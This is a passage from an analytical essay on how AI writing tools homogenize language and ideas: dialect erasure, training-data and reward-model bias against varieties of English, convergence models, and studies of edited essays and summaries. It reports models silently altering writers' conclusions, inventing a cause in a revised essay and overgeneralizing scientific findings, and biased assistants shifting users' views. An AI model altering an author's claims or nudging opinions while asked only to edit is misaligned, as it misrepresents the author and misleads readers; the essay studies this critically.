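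In *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, a conceptual paper on dialect resources, Zaghouani (2026) argues that favouring frequent forms usually means favouring the prestige variety, because that variety dominates the written record.

A language model predicts from the preceding text, so a draft full of Indian English features should make it more likely to continue in Indian English. For some dialects, this context isn't enough. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets in that dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

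The training text contains more American than British English. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms and counted them in six large collections of training text. American spellings made up 73% of the matches in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books, with the other four in between. American vocabulary was also more common in all six, but by a smaller margin. Public datasets used for later stages of training were 76% American, and those with human preferences, reward scores and safety judgments were 81% American. Companies don't publish most of their own training data, which may differ.

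African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), partly because the filters that clean web text remove it disproportionately.

An early study linked such gaps to the replies users see. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten Englishes and measured what share of each variety's features came back in the replies. The share was 78% for American English and 72% for British, but 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian and 3% for Singaporean. Among the eight varieties other than American and British, those from more populous countries tended to have more of their features returned, which suggests that the amount of training text matters.

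The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3.5. An American answering a Nigerian letter wouldn't write in Nigerian English either, and most of the retained American features are also standard in Britain. The comparison shows which English the model used by default, but not how it would have edited the letters.

### What raters reward

After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually adjust it through preference training, in which people pick the better of two answers. Often a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to get high scores from it.

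Training a model to maximize a score based on raters' choices turns a mild preference into a strong habit. If raters pick "notable" over "big" 60% of the time, a model that imitated them would write "notable" 60% of the time, but one that only maximized its score would write it every time. Companies limit this by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, so the real effect is less extreme.

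*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports evidence for both parts of this mechanism. Models trained on human feedback used certain words considerably more than models without that training, and human evaluators preferred texts containing many of these words. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement in which a model had, on average, about 12 plausible ways to continue a text before training on human feedback and about 1.2 afterwards.

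Reward models can also penalize dialect directly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in mainstream English and on machine translations of those pairs into African American English. The models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on the translated pairs, and all 17 scored the mainstream versions higher.

On text that people wrote, by contrast, nine of the 17 models scored the African American version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. African American speakers had rated the output of one of the translation tools as only moderately natural, so the models may have been penalizing awkward translation as well as dialect in the translated text. The test on human-written text was also flawed, because the researchers had to score each text without a prompt,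 which is not how reward models normally work.

Preference training seems to remove open prejudice more effectively than prejudice about dialect. Hofmann and colleagues showed models the same content in African American English and in mainstream English and asked about the writer. *Dialect vs Demographics* recounts that models described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race, but judged writers harshly when only the dialect suggested it. The gap was widest in newer models trained on human feedback.

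*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to two Nigerian varieties and to housing decisions, and finds related problems. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the bias grows when a model receives both versions together. None of these studies tested editing, but they make it less surprising that a request for "professional" prose removes dialect.

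### Why changing chatbots may not help

Writers may be pulled toward one style even when they use different companies' models, because those models can give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to models from many developers. The average embedding similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

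These numbers look less dramatic next to a suitable baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported. The baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. But neither team collected human answers, so nobody knows how similar those would have been.

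Schaeffer and colleagues' data still show a lot of agreement among models. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this figure overstates how much the models agree in general.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text from one another's models, but they couldn't test this. Even a small amount of later training data can have a large effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced a cliché of machine-written fiction, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data.

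*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found the same excess of participle clauses in nearly every model, so switching chatbots may change the favourite words in expert prose more than the register.

### Two writers and one model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically where repeated use of a model leads. They treat a writer's style as a list of how often he or she uses each feature. Let *r* be how often a writer would use a feature by preference, *q* how often the model uses it, and λ how strongly the writer conforms, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In each round of writing, the writer moves part of the way from current habit toward

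(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

The remaining distance shrinks with every round, so the writer eventually settles at this point. Learning faster only gets the writer there sooner.

Suppose Mei chooses a formal verb over a plain one 80% of the time and Tunde 40% of the time. Both use a model that does so 90% of the time. With λ at 0.5, their own habits and the model's count equally. Mei's rate becomes 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 90 = 85%, and Tunde's becomes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65%. The gap halves from 40 points to 20.

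Now suppose the company keeps retraining the model on what Mei and Tunde write, weighting them equally. The model drifts from 90% to 60%, the average of their own preferences, which brings Mei to 70% and Tunde to 50%. The gap is still 20 points because the model adds the same amount, λ*q*, to both writers' rates, and this cancels when we subtract one from the other. The gap is always (1 − λ) times the original, so retraining changes the shared norm without bringing back the lost variety.

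| | Mei | Tunde | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Shared model that never changes | 85% | 65% | 20 |
| Shared model, retrained on both writers | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Personal models, half of each update from the writer's own text | 73% | 47% | 27 |
| Personal models, updated only on the writer's own text | 80% | 40% | 40 |

The result depends on both writers conforming to the model equally. If Tunde writes in a second language and relies heavily on the unchanging model (λ = 0.8) while Mei barely uses it (λ = 0.2), they settle at 80% and 82%, and their difference almost disappears. This pattern is plausible, given how much more authors in countries such as South Korea seem to use models.

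Retraining may also do more harm than the table suggests. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that the retrained model learns the writers' average accurately. Real software that drops unlikely words would lose the rarest features in each round of retraining, as Zaghouani worries will happen to models trained on machine-written text. Preference training would also push the model back toward whatever raters like.

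Thejaswi and colleagues' model is not yet supported by data. Their simulations use invented parameters and leave out writers' colleagues, referees and everything else that shapes how people write.

### How sensible choices can add up to too much conformity

Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose λ for themselves. Each writer weighs three things: a reward *b* for sounding like the norm, because it reads as polished; a cost *c* for abandoning his or her own style; and a benefit θ from standing out. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each writer's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's. If the three values are the same for all writers, each does best by choosing

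λ = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

or 0 if *b* is no more than θ. The group as a whole does best when everyone uses the same formula with 2θ in place of θ. The difference arises because standing out takes two. When Mei moves toward the norm, she loses some distinctiveness, but everyone who valued the contrast with her loses some as well, and she has no reason to count their loss. Writers who refuse to conform are worse off too.

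With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, each writer chooses λ = 0.5, but the group would be best off if nobody conformed. Variety, measured by the average squared distance between writers, would then be four times as great. With *b* = 4, each writer chooses λ = 0.75, only slightly above the group's best level of 0.67.

If θ is zero, the two formulas agree and convergence is simply useful standardization. θ may be close to zero for many features of expert prose, since few readers of a biochemistry paper are likely to care whether its authors use "the" in an individual way.

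The reward *b* depends partly on institutions. It is high for authors whose papers keep getting rejected over their English, as many respondents to the survey by Amano and colleagues reported. If journals penalized non-standard English less and *b* fell from 2 to 1 in the example, nobody would have a reason to conform.

### Prompts, personal models and smaller edits

The simplest remedy is to ask the models to keep the writer's dialect. When Navneet and colleagues told them to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions", the average erasure per text fell from 11.6% to 8.2%, a 29% cut, with no loss of similarity in meaning. If the share of individual markers removed, 53%, fell by the same proportion, the models would still remove about 38% of them.

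In Mistral-7B, the prompt also increased what the researchers call false preservation, where "kindly" stays but no longer conveys deference, from 8% to 23% of cases. This is hard to judge when the word hasn't changed, and the researchers didn't ask any speakers of these varieties to check. Forcing the models to copy the markers worked better, cutting erasure by 47% in a trial on 200 texts.

Asking a model to write in a dialect is riskier than asking it to leave one unchanged. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate a correspondent's style, native speakers found that the replies were more stereotyped and showed less understanding of the message. GPT-4's replies seemed warmer but were 18% more stereotyped than GPT-3.5's. Kuteeva's abstract in Nigerian English, which included the word "wahala", was also stereotyped.

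Prompting looks more promising for ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made models' answers more varied, which counts against Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that lasting improvement also requires changes in training. Prompting may not work as well for dialect, because the forms a user wants can be too rare for the model to have learned well.

Developers have more options than users. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calculated the average difference in a model's internal state between African American and mainstream versions of the same text, then added it back while the model was running. This improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and extra training. The method worked on tweets, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.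 The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists ways to change preference training itself, such as keeping rare but good answers in the data.

In the theory by Thejaswi and colleagues, personal models preserve variety only to the extent that each one learns from its own user. The gap between two equally conforming writers becomes (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the original, where ρ is the share of each update that comes from the user's own text. If ρ is 0, everyone gets the same model, and Mei and Tunde end up 20 points apart. At ρ = 0.5 the gap is 27 points, and at ρ = 1 it stays at the original 40. The theory assumes that each writer's own preference never changes. If years of polished drafts changed Tunde's taste, his personal model would preserve the new taste.

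Some writers wouldn't want a model that copies them closely. A Japanese chemist who leaves out "a" and "the" may be using a chatbot to put them in. A tool that makes only the corrections grammar requires might serve her better. In the experiment by Uluslu and colleagues, such corrections left most traces of a learner's first language in place. She can also reject edits one at a time, which almost none of these experiments allowed.

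## Does a model that edits the wording also change the argument?

The most direct link between uniform prose and a narrower range of viewpoints would be a model that changes a writer's claims while polishing the wording. When asked to fix the grammar in the student essay on self-driving cars, a model reversed a premise. One example doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the changes push different writers toward the same view.

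### A trial with essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone, while the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini in a chat window however they liked. Of these 55, 28 didn't use it or used it lightly, mostly for information or criticism. The other 27 had it write a large part of the essay.

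Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. For example, if a third of the unaided essays were neutral, about 56% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The transcripts suggest how this could happen. One light user asked "How does money lead to happiness?", which assumes that it does, and the model began its answer by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". The user borrowed arguments from the answer but still argued that money leads to happiness. A heavy user had the model write the conclusion and a closing line, and submitted an essay that balanced "objective evidence" against "subjective experience".

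The trial is weaker evidence than it appears, because the heavy users chose to be heavy users. Random assignment made the 55 comparable with the 45, but didn't make the 27 heavy users comparable with any other group. Someone with no firm opinion about money has less to say and more reason to rely on a chatbot. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted the participants before analysing the essays, so they couldn't choose the grouping that gave the best result, but this doesn't remove the self-selection. They also didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, so they can't show that a neutral essay misrepresented its author.

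Randomization supports comparing the full groups of 55 and 45. Suppose again that a third of both the unaided essays and the light users' essays were neutral. Then about 45% of the 55 essays would be neutral, a gap of 11 percentage points. With groups this small, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points, so an 11-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, though they were about as satisfied. This fits the idea that the model displaced their views, but people who had no view to begin with might answer the same way.

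A neutral essay may be the best answer to this question. But if people who lean in different directions all submitted "it depends", readers would no longer see that they disagree.

### Rewriting a finished draft

The second study avoids self-selection because Abdulhai and colleagues put every essay through every kind of edit. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and asked for a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, a completion and an expansion.

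The researchers turned each draft into an embedding and plotted it on the two dimensions along which the essays differed most. The students' own revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in the same direction, into an area of the plot where no student's essay had been. Grammar edits also moved the essays that way, but much less.

How far the models shifted the essays depended heavily on the instruction. Measured with one embedding model, GPT-5 mini and Gemini shifted essays by 0.24 to 0.35 under the "minimal" prompt but by only about 0.04 to 0.05 when correcting grammar. The "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so its large shifts are weak evidence about light editing. The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is closer to what a cautious author would ask.

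The edits also changed essays more when the models received the expert's comments. In measurements with a second embedding model, grammar edits shifted essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, compared with 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they gave the models some reason to change the argument, even though the prompt mentioned only grammar.

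The essays probably moved in a common direction partly because their register changed. General revisions cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and raised the number of adjectives by 57% to 90%. Essays that lose "I" and gain adjectives would move the same way in an embedding even if their arguments stayed intact. The study's baseline was students revising their own work. They may change less than professional editors would, and the study included no professional editors.

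The edited essays show changes in the argument. One student opened with a crash that injured a roommate's friends, weighed the case for self-driving cars and concluded against buying one. The table compares the student's drafts with GPT-5 mini's versions.

| Version | Would the writer buy one? | View of the cars in general |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first draft | No | Wary |
| Student's own revision | No | Society should not popularize them |
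| Grammar edit | No | Wary |
| "Minimal" edit | No | Wary |
| General revision | Not "now" | Supports "continued development and careful integration" |
| Completion | Not until they are demonstrably reliable | Supports "regulated deployment" |

The student's second draft opposed the cars more firmly, while the model's heavier edits moved toward qualified support. The general revision also blamed the crash on "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention, though the student had mentioned only a windy and slippery road. If a doctor accepted a similar change in a case report, it would include a cause nobody had observed.

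The grammar edit kept the conclusion but changed "one point to support" self-driving cars to "one strong argument in favor". It also improved the argument by turning the student's assumption that the cars would be electric into a condition, "if self-driving cars are electric".

Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models often changed writers' conclusions, but they give examples like these instead of a count. The 86 essays also share one topic, so a drift toward favouring self-driving cars could reflect a bias toward that technology or a general tendency to make arguments sound more positive.

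### What a similarity score of 0.95 can miss

Sourati and colleagues concluded from a rewriting experiment that the models flatten style but keep the core meaning. They based this on the similarity scores between the original and rewritten texts, 87% of which were above 0.95.

Sourati and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, that scores even unrelated texts well above 0. *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports a score of 0.70 for a sentence about a recession and a botanical description of tulips. *OpenAI vs SBERT embeddings on similar vs dissimilar texts*, a programmer's notebook, records 0.85 for two different samples of web text. These are informal checks on a few texts, but if unrelated texts score between 0.70 and 0.85, then a score of 0.95 is only two-thirds to five-sixths of the way from unrelated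 to identical.

Other embedding models have the same quirk to different degrees. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared scores from six of them with people's ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that scored about 0.8 with one model had an average human rating of 0.76, while pairs with the same score from another averaged 0.19. MiniLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues used for many of their plots, was one of the better ones. Tacheny didn't test ada-002.

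A more serious problem for this purpose is that embeddings are poor at detecting contradiction. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. That example is worse than average, but across many pairs of sentences that people rated as nearly equivalent, the models still scored the negation as closer in just under a quarter of cases.

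In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) found something similar with degrees of certainty. They compared three sentences with "Global warming is real", using MPNet, a popular embedding model, and a version of it they had trained further on negated and hedged sentences.

| Compared with "Global warming is real" | MPNet | After further training |
|---|---|---|
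| Flat denial, calling it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Doubt, calling the evidence insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement, ruling out any doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet rated the flat denial as closer to the original than the emphatic agreement was. The extra training corrected the order, so the error is avoidable, but the training also made the model somewhat less accurate on general tasks such as retrieval.

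These tests used single sentences. In a 200-word abstract, a reversed comparison or a missing "perhaps" changes only one of eight or ten sentences, so it would probably lower the score even less. Counting hedges such as "may" and "perhaps" wouldn't solve the problem either. Truong and colleagues cite the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which contains no hedging word but expresses a lot of uncertainty.

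The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to, because every text in a collection can stay close to its original and still move slightly in the same direction as the others. Neither a high similarity score nor a large shift in an embedding can show whether an argument changed, so someone, ideally the author, has to read both versions.

### Scientific claims

Small changes in scope and certainty matter more in a research paper than in a student essay, because a finding's meaning depends largely on who took part and how sure the researchers are. A paper might report that a drug reduced relapse among 60 adults with mild depression. Shortening this to "The drug reduces relapse in depression" makes it easier to read but extends the claim to millions of people who weren't studied.

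Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models against the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the rates may not hold in 2026, but the trend gave no reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

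A model has more freedom when it summarizes than when it edits, because it has to leave things out. But an author who asks a chatbot to draft an abstract, or to cut one to 150 words, is asking for a summary. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that biomedical authors use models most in abstracts and Discussion sections, which is also where they state how far a result extends. Asking for accuracy wasn't enough to prevent the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature setting, but most people who use a chatbot through its website can't.

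Models pushed the essays about money toward neutrality but made scientific conclusions bolder. Both changes may come from a preference for what sounds reasonable to general readers, who tend to like balanced opinions and clear findings, though neither study tested this. In both cases, the edited text no longer showed how committed the author was to a claim. Kourilova-Urbanczik's advice to non-native authors on words like "may" and "might" was also about expressing that commitment. The risk is greater for those authors, because someone who uses a model for help with English may be less able to notice that "was associated with" has become "led to".

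### When the writer's opinion changes too

In the cases so far, the author could in principle have undone the model's changes to the text, but a writer who has come to agree with the model's version has no reason to do so.

AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment in which people who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue moved toward that side. Most of them didn't notice the assistant's bias. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," said Naaman, who worked on both this experiment and the one with Indian and American writers.

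Naaman's team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, has since published a much larger version. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardized tests and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, while others saw autocomplete suggestions that leaned one way. In a survey afterwards, those who had seen the biased suggestions had moved toward the assistant's position.

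Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of heavy users with unaided writers. It is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary use. The researchers biased the assistant on purpose, whereas a scientist who asks for help with a paragraph usually gets whatever leaning the model already has. That leaning may be weak, or absent on a technical question. The survey also came right after the writing task, when people may want their answers to match what they just wrote.

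Experts probably resist a model's influence better on some matters than on others. An epidemiologist who has spent three years on a dataset is unlikely to change her mind about her main result because of an autocomplete suggestion. She may be easier to sway in the last paragraph of her Discussion, where she speculates about causes or policy and may not decide what she thinks until she starts writing.

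### Do people with the same assistant produce more similar ideas?

A model could also reduce the variety of ideas in a group by offering everyone the same ones, without changing anyone's mind. Doshi and Hauser (2024) drew attention to this worry with an experiment in which a model's ideas improved short stories but made them more alike.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 measured effects from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They defined homogenization as a loss of diversity in meaning across users. Their statistical model allowed for the fact that several effects came from the same study, and the result held up when they varied the analysis. Using AI made people's output slightly but significantly more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives the size as *d* = 0.334, or a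 third of a standard deviation. To picture this, suppose we measured the similarity of output in many groups, half with AI and half without. If we then picked one group of each kind at random, the AI group would be the more uniform one about 59% of the time, where no effect would give 50%.

This effect is small, but PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that it appeared in quasi-experiments as well as laboratory tasks. Quasi-experiments compare people in real settings without assigning them at random. De Rooij and Biskjaer liken the effect to fixation, the tendency of people who have seen an example to produce similar ideas. A popular model can give similar examples to millions of people at once, while a teacher's example influences only one class.

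The pooled studies are about creative work, where there is no correct answer to converge on. Chemists who analyse the same data should reach similar conclusions, but they have more freedom in choosing what to study next, which explanations to consider and which objections to answer. The finding is therefore more relevant to a chemist who asks a model to suggest research questions than to one who asks it to add a missing "the" or "a".

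## Does variety of language carry variety of knowledge?

A model that turns a Nigerian economist's draft into American English changes her wording, and her readers may lose some knowledge as well. Sourati and colleagues expect variety of language and variety of knowledge to be lost together. This could happen for any of three unrelated reasons. The language people use could shape how they think. People who write in different languages could study different places and problems, and so have different evidence. Or the words and polite forms of a language variety could carry information that disappears when an editor replaces them.

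### Does language shape thought?

Linguistic relativity, often called the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, is the idea that speakers of different languages think differently because of their languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Philosophy of Linguistics*, Benjamin Lee Whorf presented it as a discovery he had made by analysing languages. Later researchers have tested narrower versions, many of them about colour.

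Russian has separate words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*). *Perceiving colour through a language lens* (Kapelle and Flecken, 2025) reviews 72 papers on language and colour perception and describes a well-known experiment on the two blues. Russian speakers told two shades apart more easily when the shades had different Russian names, while English speakers showed no such advantage. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to do a verbal task at the same time, which kept them from using the colour words. So the words seem to help people during the task without permanently changing how they see blue. But other studies have found that a competing verbal task can leave the effect in place or even strengthen it, especially in bilinguals.

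The effects of grammar are also inconsistent. In *Feminine fox, not so feminine box*, Brand, Preininger and colleagues (2025) tested 4,621 people, including native speakers of Czech, which gives every noun a gender. The Czech speakers' ideas about animals tended to match the gender of the noun, even when they took the test in English. For objects such as boxes, the evidence was much weaker and came only from tasks that asked about gender directly.

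The best estimate of how much language shifts bilinguals' responses comes from a doctoral dissertation, *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals* (2024). It pools 63 samples (6,693 people) in which researchers assigned bilinguals to do a culturally relevant task in one of their two languages. Responses shifted toward the norms of the assigned language by 0.27 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each language condition, the one using English would give the more typically English answer only about 58% of the time. Vocabulary and grammar may not be the cause, since being addressed in English could remind people how they behave among English speakers.

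All of these experiments compare separate languages, and the differences between two Englishes are presumably smaller. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, found that relations among 196 basic concepts differed more between less closely related languages, but their data are word embeddings from multilingual models rather than people's judgments. I know of no evidence that writing "discuss about" instead of "discuss" changes how an engineer thinks. A Korean chemist may think a little differently when she works in English, but any such change happens when she switches languages, before a chatbot edits her writing.

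### Evidence that never reaches English

The case that research in different languages contains different evidence is much stronger. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages for tests of whether a conservation measure works. They found 1,234 such studies in languages other than English and compared them with 4,412 English-language studies that met the same criteria. To compare where the studies took place, they divided the map into two-degree squares of latitude and longitude.

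| | Covered only by studies in other languages | Increase over English-language coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Map squares | 238 | 25% |
| Amphibian species | 9 | 5% |
| Bird species | 217 | 32% |
| Mammal species | 64 | 9% |

In 10 of the 16 languages, the extra studies were significantly more likely than English-language studies to use weaker designs, such as measuring a population only after the intervention. A weak study of a bird may still be more useful than none, particularly if the alternative is to extrapolate from a different species on another continent.

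Little conservation research in languages other than English reaches international assessments. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, found that 35.6% of the conservation documents they located from 2014 were not in English. Only 4% of the evidence in the global assessments of the main intergovernmental body on biodiversity came from sources in other languages, according to *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models* (2025). *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation* (2022) reports, for example, that most of the information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats exists only in Japanese.

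The answer is different in medicine. *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* (Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing every non-English study from 70 reports by Germany's agency for assessing treatments. Conclusions changed in four reports, which is 6% of the total but 11% of the 38 that included non-English studies. Of the 13 conclusions affected, 12 changed only because no usable data remained. In the other case, removing a German study turned an inconclusive result on pain after shoulder surgery into a hint of benefit. All ten studies whose removal changed a conclusion had a high risk of bias.

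The two results are compatible if foreign-language evidence matters more for local subjects. A shoulder operation should work about as well in Lyon as in Leeds, so an English-language trial can stand in for a French one. Fieldwork on a Japanese bat has to be done where the bat lives, so English-language studies are less likely to replace Japanese ones.

Researchers writing in different languages sometimes ask different questions about the same subject. *What Difference Does Language Make?* (Vu, Rigg and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel reviews of English-language and Vietnamese-language papers on climate change and the health of outdoor workers in Asian cities. The English-language papers often measured health by hospital admissions or deaths. Those in Vietnamese also covered digestive, urinary and balance disorders, which Vu and colleagues connect with Vietnam's more holistic medical tradition.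 But the Vietnamese papers covered women and migrants much less, and all but one concentrated on workers in formal jobs.

There were only eight Vietnamese papers and 18 English ones, so any one difference could be due to chance. Vu and colleagues also mention causes other than language. Vietnamese journals address readers who care about Vietnamese policy, and their authors often avoid criticizing the government.

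In all these cases, the knowledge comes from where researchers work and whom they write for. If the bat specialist has a model translate her paper into ordinary American prose, English readers lose nothing and gain access to her findings. People closer to home may lose out. Of the directors of protected areas in Spain whom Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland cite, 54% called language a barrier, and more publishing in English won't help them unless someone also translates from English into Spanish. ECSPM's *Translation as Epistemic Infrastructure* (2026) makes such two-way translation a condition for repairing the damage.

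### New ideas in ordinary academic prose

People can also bring new ideas to a field while writing the same kind of English as everyone else in it. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They used software to extract the main concepts from each thesis, then counted the pairs that no earlier thesis had linked. Lilian Bruch's thesis, for instance, was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys". The median thesis made four new links, and about half of all new links never appeared in a later thesis.

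Women and nonwhite students introduced more new links between concepts than men and white students in the same discipline, university and year, but other scholars took up each of their links less often. Part of the gap in uptake between men and women may arise because women more often connected distant concepts, and other scholars are slower to adopt such links. Even among students whose ideas were equally novel or equally influential, those from groups that were a minority in their discipline were less likely to become research faculty.

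A new link isn't necessarily a good one, and the study inferred gender and race from names and didn't measure how the students wrote. Still, American universities expect formal academic English in a thesis, so the variety of ideas the study found survived a great deal of standardization. Conforming in their prose evidently didn't get the students equal attention.

### What a standard version leaves out

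The remaining possibility is that the wording itself carries information. The most worrying professional example comes from the courts. Certifying organizations require American court reporters to be at least 95% accurate, but don't test them on nonstandard dialects. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues had court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe everyday African American English. On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right, according to Taylor Jones's summary on Language Jones. Black reporters did no better than white ones. The reporters failed to paraphrase what they had heard 77% of the time, according to Language Magazine. Some errors changed who was recorded as having done what.

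These reporters were listening to speech, so accent caused part of the trouble. A chatbot editing a typed draft doesn't have that problem, but like the reporters, it has to understand a dialect before converting it into standard English, and readers can't tell from a fluent result that it misunderstood.

Converting dialect spelling to a standard form can lose information even when the editor understands every word. Zaghouani gives the example of a Gulf Arabic word that people spell *chinna*, as they pronounce it, and that a standard spelling system changes to *kinna*. Because the system also writes *kinna* for people who say it with a "k", readers can't tell from the standard form how the writer pronounces the word. The change removes data a linguist could use, but probably nothing a doctor would need from the same sentence in a patient's message.

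Karen Bennett, a translation scholar in Lisbon, argues in *Epistemicide! The tale of a predatory discourse* (2007) that English academic writing, which developed alongside the new science of the seventeenth century, assumes that the world consists of facts for a detached observer to report. Portuguese scholarship in the humanities often doesn't make this assumption, so translators have to rebuild the texts to get them published in English. She calls the result "epistemicide", the killing of a way of knowing, a term she took from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos.

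*Discourses of knowledge* (Bennett, 2014) includes translations that let us check how much is lost. One is of a Portuguese archaeology abstract that spends some 50 words on the surveys and traditions behind a planned museum of boats and shipbuilding before it mentions the museum. Bennett's English version puts the museum first, a change of order that most readers would welcome. But the Portuguese also says that the project took account of its "target public", which becomes "research into target markets" in the final English. This wording replaces an audience with customers and suggests that the authors did market research.

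Another case is a psychology text on anorexia, written in 26 short numbered paragraphs with excerpts of Portuguese poetry. Its first-person narrator sees himself only through the eyes of a person he loves, and wants no body if that person wants him without one. English-language publishers have repeatedly rejected the text. An editor could restate its hypothesis in one sentence: some patients may stop eating to satisfy what they take to be another person's wish. That version would be easier to test, but it would omit the description of how the patient feels, which the author considers the point of the text.

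An obvious objection to Bennett is that standard English can express anything a dialect or a foreign tradition can, though it may need more words. Her own translation of the anorexia text supports this, since it is readable English and the text's genre was what kept it out. She has also softened her position. In *Translating knowledge in the multilingual paradigm*, Bennett (2023) writes that she developed the argument when the dominance of English looked unassailable, and that multilingual scholarship has since challenged that assumption.

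I think the objection is right that standard English can express the full meaning of a phrase like "do the needful", but it is less helpful about what happens in practice. The model that polished the Indian email lost that meaning. Someone who asks for concise, professional prose will usually get the nearest common phrase, and keeping the full meaning would take more words and an author who noticed the difference.

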